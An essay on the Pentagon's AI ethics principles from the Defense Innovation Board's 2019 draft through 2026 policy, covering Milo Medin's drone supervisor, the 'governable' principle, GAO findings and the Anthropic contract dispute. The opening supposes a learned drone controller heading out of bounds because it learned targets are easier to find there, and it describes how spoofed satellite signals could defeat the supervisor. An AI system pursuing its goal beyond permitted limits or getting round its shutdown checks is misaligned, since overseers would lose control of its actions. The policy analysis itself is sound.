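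Suppose that a learned program steers a patrol drone at 50 metres per second inside a permitted area. A separate processor, with its own satellite receiver, enforces one rule: if the drone comes within 500 metres of the edge, the processor disconnects the learned program and a conventional autopilot flies the drone home. The drone would cross that margin in 10 seconds. If an operator needed 15 seconds to notice the problem and get a command through, the drone would already be 250 metres outside the area. The processor can react in a fraction of a second. The rule applies in the same way whether the learned program headed for the edge because its training data was bad, because it was hacked, or because it had learned that targets are easier to find on the other side.

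The rule does not prevent harms that nobody thought to list. The drone could stay well inside its area and fly so close to a foreign warship that the crew opens fire. The processor also depends on its receiver, so an enemy who sends false satellite signals could let the drone leave its area or make the processor send it home when nothing is wrong. And if the drone has already passed a mistaken target to an artillery unit's computer, recalling the drone does not stop the guns. Engineers could add rules for each of these cases, but the reason for having the supervisor was its simplicity, and every new rule makes it more complicated and harder to test.

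Medin expected the Pentagon's hardest questions to come in cyber operations, where "you don't have the ability to limit scope in the same way" as in the physical world, and where linked systems can have consequences that are hard to understand. The drone's rule works because someone can draw a boundary on a map. The nearest equivalent on a network is a list of permitted addresses, but a permitted server may also hold a hospital's records, and an attack on it may spread to machines not on the list.

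The board suggested safeguards for systems that might escalate a conflict by accident. It modelled them on the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices hit preset levels. The safeguards would include limits on the force a system may use, extra layers of authorisation, and keeping AI cyber systems separate from one another. These would reduce the risk, but the analogy is imperfect because an exchange can stop all its traders at once, while a military can't pause the enemy's systems.

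### Trust in military engineering

Medin also argued that the Pentagon already had ethical principles, a sophisticated engineering process, and after-action reviews in which units study what went wrong. He credited the whole process with reducing collateral damage, and said the military's concern that its systems work as intended "will not change with AI-based systems". McQuade likewise wanted to add only what AI specifically required. The board's favourite evidence was the Navy's nuclear-powered ships, which had run for more than 6,900 reactor-years without a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed people or marine life.

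That is an impressive safety record, but the Pentagon achieved it with a technology whose behaviour engineers understand well. The board itself admitted that existing tests fall short for some machine learning, so it is risky to assume that the Pentagon will repeat that success with AI. Medin had also spent his first years on the board telling officials that they bought software badly and left systems in use despite known flaws. He may have thought the military's weapons engineers were better than its software buyers, but much of an AI weapon is software.

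After-action review is also limited because it begins only after the harm is done. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* recalled the USS Vincennes, a Navy cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The incident did not involve machine learning. The Pentagon put substantial resources into finding out why it happened, which supports Medin's claim that the military takes such failures seriously but doesn't show that its procedures reliably prevent them.

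### The critics of 2019

Some early critics questioned whether the principles would change anything. CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019), a commentary from a Washington think tank, called them a milestone but warned that the real challenge would be adopting and implementing them, which would take support from senior officers and more technical expertise inside the Pentagon. The board had partly anticipated this by assigning most of its recommendations to particular offices, though it could also have proposed deadlines for those offices to report.

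Arms control advocates wanted firmer limits. Klare thought the board had sought a middle course, opening the way to more military AI while reassuring sceptics. The Arms Control Association, where he was a senior visiting fellow, had asked for human control over all weapons and for autonomous systems to deactivate automatically if they lost contact with their operators. Neither demand is in the principles. The approved text covers systems that behave in unintended ways, but a drone that has lost contact may still be doing what its designers intended. Medin's kind of supervisor could easily enforce the deactivation rule by counting the seconds since the last signal. The obvious military objection is that an enemy could then disable the weapons by jamming their radios. That is a serious problem for a weapon in battle, but much less so for a patrol drone that can fly home.

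Brookings focused on human judgment. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the board kept the phrase without making it more precise. The board defended this by quoting American diplomats who argued in 2016 that no single standard could suit every weapon and setting. They were right about a single standard, but the Pentagon could write separate ones for, say, missile defence and patrol drones. The risk taxonomy, which Brookings considered one of the board's most thoughtful recommendations, would have been a natural place to start.

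Brookings also saw common ground between the Pentagon and campaigners for a treaty, because neither wants weapons that run out of control. That agreement covers malfunctions, but the campaigners also object to a weapon that works as intended and kills someone without a person having chosen the target. An off switch for unintended behaviour doesn't address that objection.

The board did not say when, if ever, a machine may make that choice. When reporters raised combat, McQuade replied that the board's focus was "as much on non-combat as on combat systems". This was true, and the 2012 directive already covered autonomous weapons, but neither point resolves the question. The board's other statements did not settle it either. In the supporting document, the board wrote that the use of force "requires human deliberation" but also that humans cannot be "in the loop" all the time. Schmidt told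 reporters that the Pentagon should not cross a certain line, because doing so would violate the notion of "a human in the loop".

These statements are compatible if a commander can deliberate before launch and leave the choice of individual targets to the machine. Campaigners would reject that reading, but the principles do not exclude it. Breaking Defense concluded that the principles could conceivably permit a "killer robot" as long as the people who designed and commanded it answered for what it did. In his reported remarks, Medin did not say whether a machine should be allowed to choose individual targets. A hardware block of the kind he described could stop a weapon from firing without a person's command, but the Pentagon would first have to decide to require that command.

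## The principles in Pentagon policy and Medin's later work, 2020 to 2026

Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted the five AI principles on 21 February 2020, less than four months after the board approved them. The Pentagon announced them three days later and applied them to both combat and office work. It kept the five names but changed the wording of every principle.

### The adopted text

The table compares the main phrases in the Defense Innovation Board's principles with those in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*.

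| Principle | The board, October 2019 | The Pentagon, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" answer for "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "DoD personnel" answer for "development, deployment, and use", and must also exercise "care" |
| Equitable | "avoid unintended bias" that would harm people | "minimize unintended bias" |
| Traceable | "technical experts" understand the technology | "relevant personnel" understand it |
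| Reliable | a "domain of use", with tests of "robustness" | defined "uses", with tests of "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |

The Pentagon dropped the words "human or automated", returning almost exactly to the draft that Danny Hillis had persuaded the board to change. The sentence again does not mention a person. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, by then director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told reporters that "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, which leaves open who or what does it. Klare, in the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles*, paraphrased the principle as giving this ability to "human operators". The text does not require a human operator, but neither did the board's version, so the practical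 loss is small.

The Pentagon also cut the word "escalatory". "Unintended behavior" still covers a system that escalates a conflict by accident, but the principle no longer mentions escalation, the danger for which the board had designed its circuit breakers.

The Pentagon changed "avoid" bias to "minimize" bias. The new verb is weaker but more realistic, since engineers can rarely remove all bias from a learned system. The Pentagon also broadened the principle by dropping the condition that the bias must harm people. The principle would now cover a model that keeps sending too few spare parts to one base.

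The removal of "outcomes" may matter more. If an officer used a target-recognition system exactly as the manual instructs and it marked an ambulance as a military truck, someone would be responsible for the result under the board's text. The officer could argue that the adopted text limits her responsibility to using the system properly, although the law of war would still apply to her. The phrase "DoD personnel" also leaves out engineers at private companies, whom the board had made partly responsible.

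The change to "relevant personnel" strengthened the principles, because the term can include the people who operate a system, who need to understand it at least as much as the experts do. But the change from "robustness" to "effectiveness" lowered the standard. A system that recognises tanks well in a clear desert is effective there, but it may still fail in snow or when an enemy paints the tanks. The Pentagon also replaced the board's "should" with "will" in every principle, which is a firmer commitment.

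Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, said in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project." She added that "appropriate" judgment could mean many things. Shanahan answered that the principles were intentionally broad, because specific restrictions could go out of date and hamper soldiers. That is a fair defence of general principles if more specific rules follow. He also said the principles were helping the Pentagon regain support from the technology industry after Google's withdrawal from Project Maven. That remark lends some support to Suchman's charge, but a policy can improve an institution's image and still constrain it, so whether she was right depends on what the Pentagon did next.

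### From principles to procedures

The Department of Defense (2021) reaffirmed the principles in the adopted wording on 26 May 2021, in a memo from the deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks. She set out six "tenets" for what the Pentagon now called Responsible AI, covering oversight, troops' trust in the systems they use, purchasing, written requirements, cooperation with outsiders and a trained workforce. Under trust, she asked for testing that included real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback, all of which engineers can build.

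Hicks also set deadlines, which the board had not. She gave a new Responsible AI Working Council 150 days, until late October 2021, to finish a plan. The board had wanted a senior steering committee reporting to the deputy secretary, but the council's members were colonels, Navy captains and civilians of similar rank. The plan, known as the Pathway, came out in 2022. It divided the work into 64 "lines of effort" and assigned each to an office, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

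In January 2023 the Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons. It kept the 2012 wording on human judgment and added that AI in such weapons must be consistent with the principles. This gave the principles firmer standing than the memos had, at least for weapons that meet the directive's definitions. Those definitions are in dispute. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026), Tan argued that they needed an update because nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

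In November 2023 the Pentagon replaced its 2018 AI strategy, and guidance on carrying out the new one followed in March 2024, according to GAO. The United States also promoted a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI. Sasha Baker, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, said in an article carried by the 315th Airlift Wing that the declaration built on the department's ethical principles and its policies on autonomous weapons. By then the principles had influenced weapons policy, planning and diplomacy, which is more than one would expect from Suchman's phrase.

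The evidence from individual projects is less encouraging. GAO surveyed ten officials who were each helping to build a different AI system for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. Most projects had taken at least first steps towards the six tenets. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and the Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, so ten answers cannot show how common these gaps are. The uncertainty about monitoring is still worrying because the kind of supervisor Medin described in 2019 is useful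 only if someone builds it in and keeps it running.

Part of the difficulty is that the tenets rest on a memo, "so it's not a department instruction", as Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR. The Pentagon also had few people to promote them. It had authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. The working council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to GAO findings quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The Pentagon agreed to define the council's role and address the staffing shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October 2026.

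### "Speed wins"

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth changed the emphasis in an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon had called itself since September 2025, set out to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it. He ordered the Pentagon to arrange to give its users the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He also listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with power to waive any requirement not in a statute.

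Medin and the board had also pressed for speed, but the board wanted extensive testing for the highest-stakes software. Thirty days is enough to install an office chatbot, but it is very little time to find out how a new model behaves in a weapon.

Hegseth announced the strategy on 12 January. In the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*, he said: "Gone are the days of equitable AI". He redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful" systems that people use securely and within the law. He was objecting to what he called social justice, but the equitable principle is about unintended bias. The two aims overlap more than his language suggested, since a system that mistakes civilians for fighters isn't objectively truthful either. The new definition has no counterpart to the governable principle, so a system could give accurate answers and obey the law in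 normal use but still have no means of shutdown when it malfunctions.

Defense One (2026) noted that the strategy did not mention the ethical use of AI. Later policy has been mixed. In June President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security under which commanders and agency heads "remain accountable" for meeting their obligations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). That resembles the responsible principle. Harper reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026) that in October the Pentagon told its purchasing officials how to apply Trump's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

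### Whether the principles are still in force

The principles appear to be in force in December 2026, but the official record is not entirely clear. Hegseth neither named nor rescinded them in the January strategy. GAO wrote in October, in the present tense, that Responsible AI "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles". In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to create a framework for assessing AI models, including compliance with the principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

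The doubt comes from Hegseth's order that "all existing AI policy guidance" must align with his strategy, a phrase broad enough to include the principles. The Barrier Removal Board could probably also exempt a project from rules set only by memo. It could not waive the framework, which Congress wrote into law, but the law does not obviously stop a defence secretary from rewriting the principles.

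The question is becoming more urgent. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that Hegseth proposed the command at the end of September 2026, and that an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it two months later. With such a command, the Pentagon would have to decide what "the ability to disengage or deactivate" means for many more systems.

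### The companies and their limits

Google's position had changed a great deal since the Maven protest. In February 2025 it dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gives its staff access to commercial AI models, starting with Google's Gemini. In his January speech Hegseth thanked Google for making the app available to about three million people. He said that Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, would follow, and that leading models would soon run on the Pentagon's classified networks too.

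In the January strategy, Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days. A supplier that accepts this language cannot forbid any lawful military use. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Anthropic insisted during contract talks in February 2026 that the Pentagon not use the company's Claude models to govern autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of American citizens. Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set the rules for its use of AI products.

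On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

Hegseth had a reasonable argument about who should decide. Voters can remove a government but not a company's managers, who answer to its owners, and a commander needs to know that a supplier will not withdraw a tool in the middle of an operation. But a contract can settle limits on a tool's use in advance, and the Pentagon remains free to buy from someone else. The dispute also exposed a weakness in the principles. The Pentagon can revise them, or its directive on autonomous weapons, without asking anyone outside the government, but it would need the company's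 consent to change a limit in a signed contract. A company that doubts the policy will last therefore has a reason to want the limit in its contract, even if it trusts current officials.

Google's employees had pressed their company to leave military work in 2018, whereas the company that the government punished in 2026 was willing to do military work but wanted conditions. The board had hoped that its principles would help the Pentagon and the technology companies trust each other, but they were not enough in the 2026 case.

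### Medin after the board

Medin was not among the members present in March 2020 at the board's first public meeting after the adoption. The board's minutes list him as a voting member at an online meeting on 15 September 2020. His only recorded contribution at that meeting was to agree with McQuade that the board should split a large project on digital engineering (the use of computer models to design and test equipment) into smaller pieces.

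Other members spent much of that meeting on how to test AI systems, a problem their principles had left open. Hillis sorted the uncertainty in a system by whether it lies in the inputs, the function or the outputs. Murray contrasted a fighter aircraft, whose physical limits engineers know, with cyber operations, where the boundaries are hard to see. Medin had made much the same point to reporters a year earlier. The members hoped to have a paper ready for their next public meeting.

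The September minutes are the last known record of Medin at a board meeting, and the exact date he left is not known. Early in 2021 the new defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, dismissed the members of most Pentagon advisory boards, including this one, so Medin's term probably ended then at the latest. The Pentagon later merged the board with the older Defense Science Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board. The under secretary for research and engineering chooses the new board's study topics. The new board's website lists 18 members, none of whom sat on the Defense Innovation Board with Medin in 2020.

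Medin left Google after almost 11 years, which puts his departure around autumn 2021. He then founded Logos Space Services and became its chief executive. According to Silicon Flatirons, the company is building a "dual-use" constellation of satellites in low Earth orbit, intended for both military and civilian customers. It plans to sell mainly to organisations that want private networks with the same multi-gigabit speeds for sending and receiving, and to make the service resistant to jamming and other electronic attack.

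The design has much in common with the shared networks he had recommended to the Pentagon in 2019. Logos plans to use MPLS, a standard technique that labels data so that equipment can send it along chosen paths. MPLS also lets one network carry many customers' traffic without mixing it. A satellite network could let some military traffic avoid the untrusted foreign networks that had worried him and Louie, but its users would have to trust Logos.

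If the Pentagon buys the service, Medin will be supplying the kind of network he once advised it to seek. His interest is more direct than it was at Google, where wireless was one business among many. But engineers often start companies to solve problems they have described for years, and Medin founded his after he left the board. Nothing on record suggests that he had it in mind when he gave the advice.
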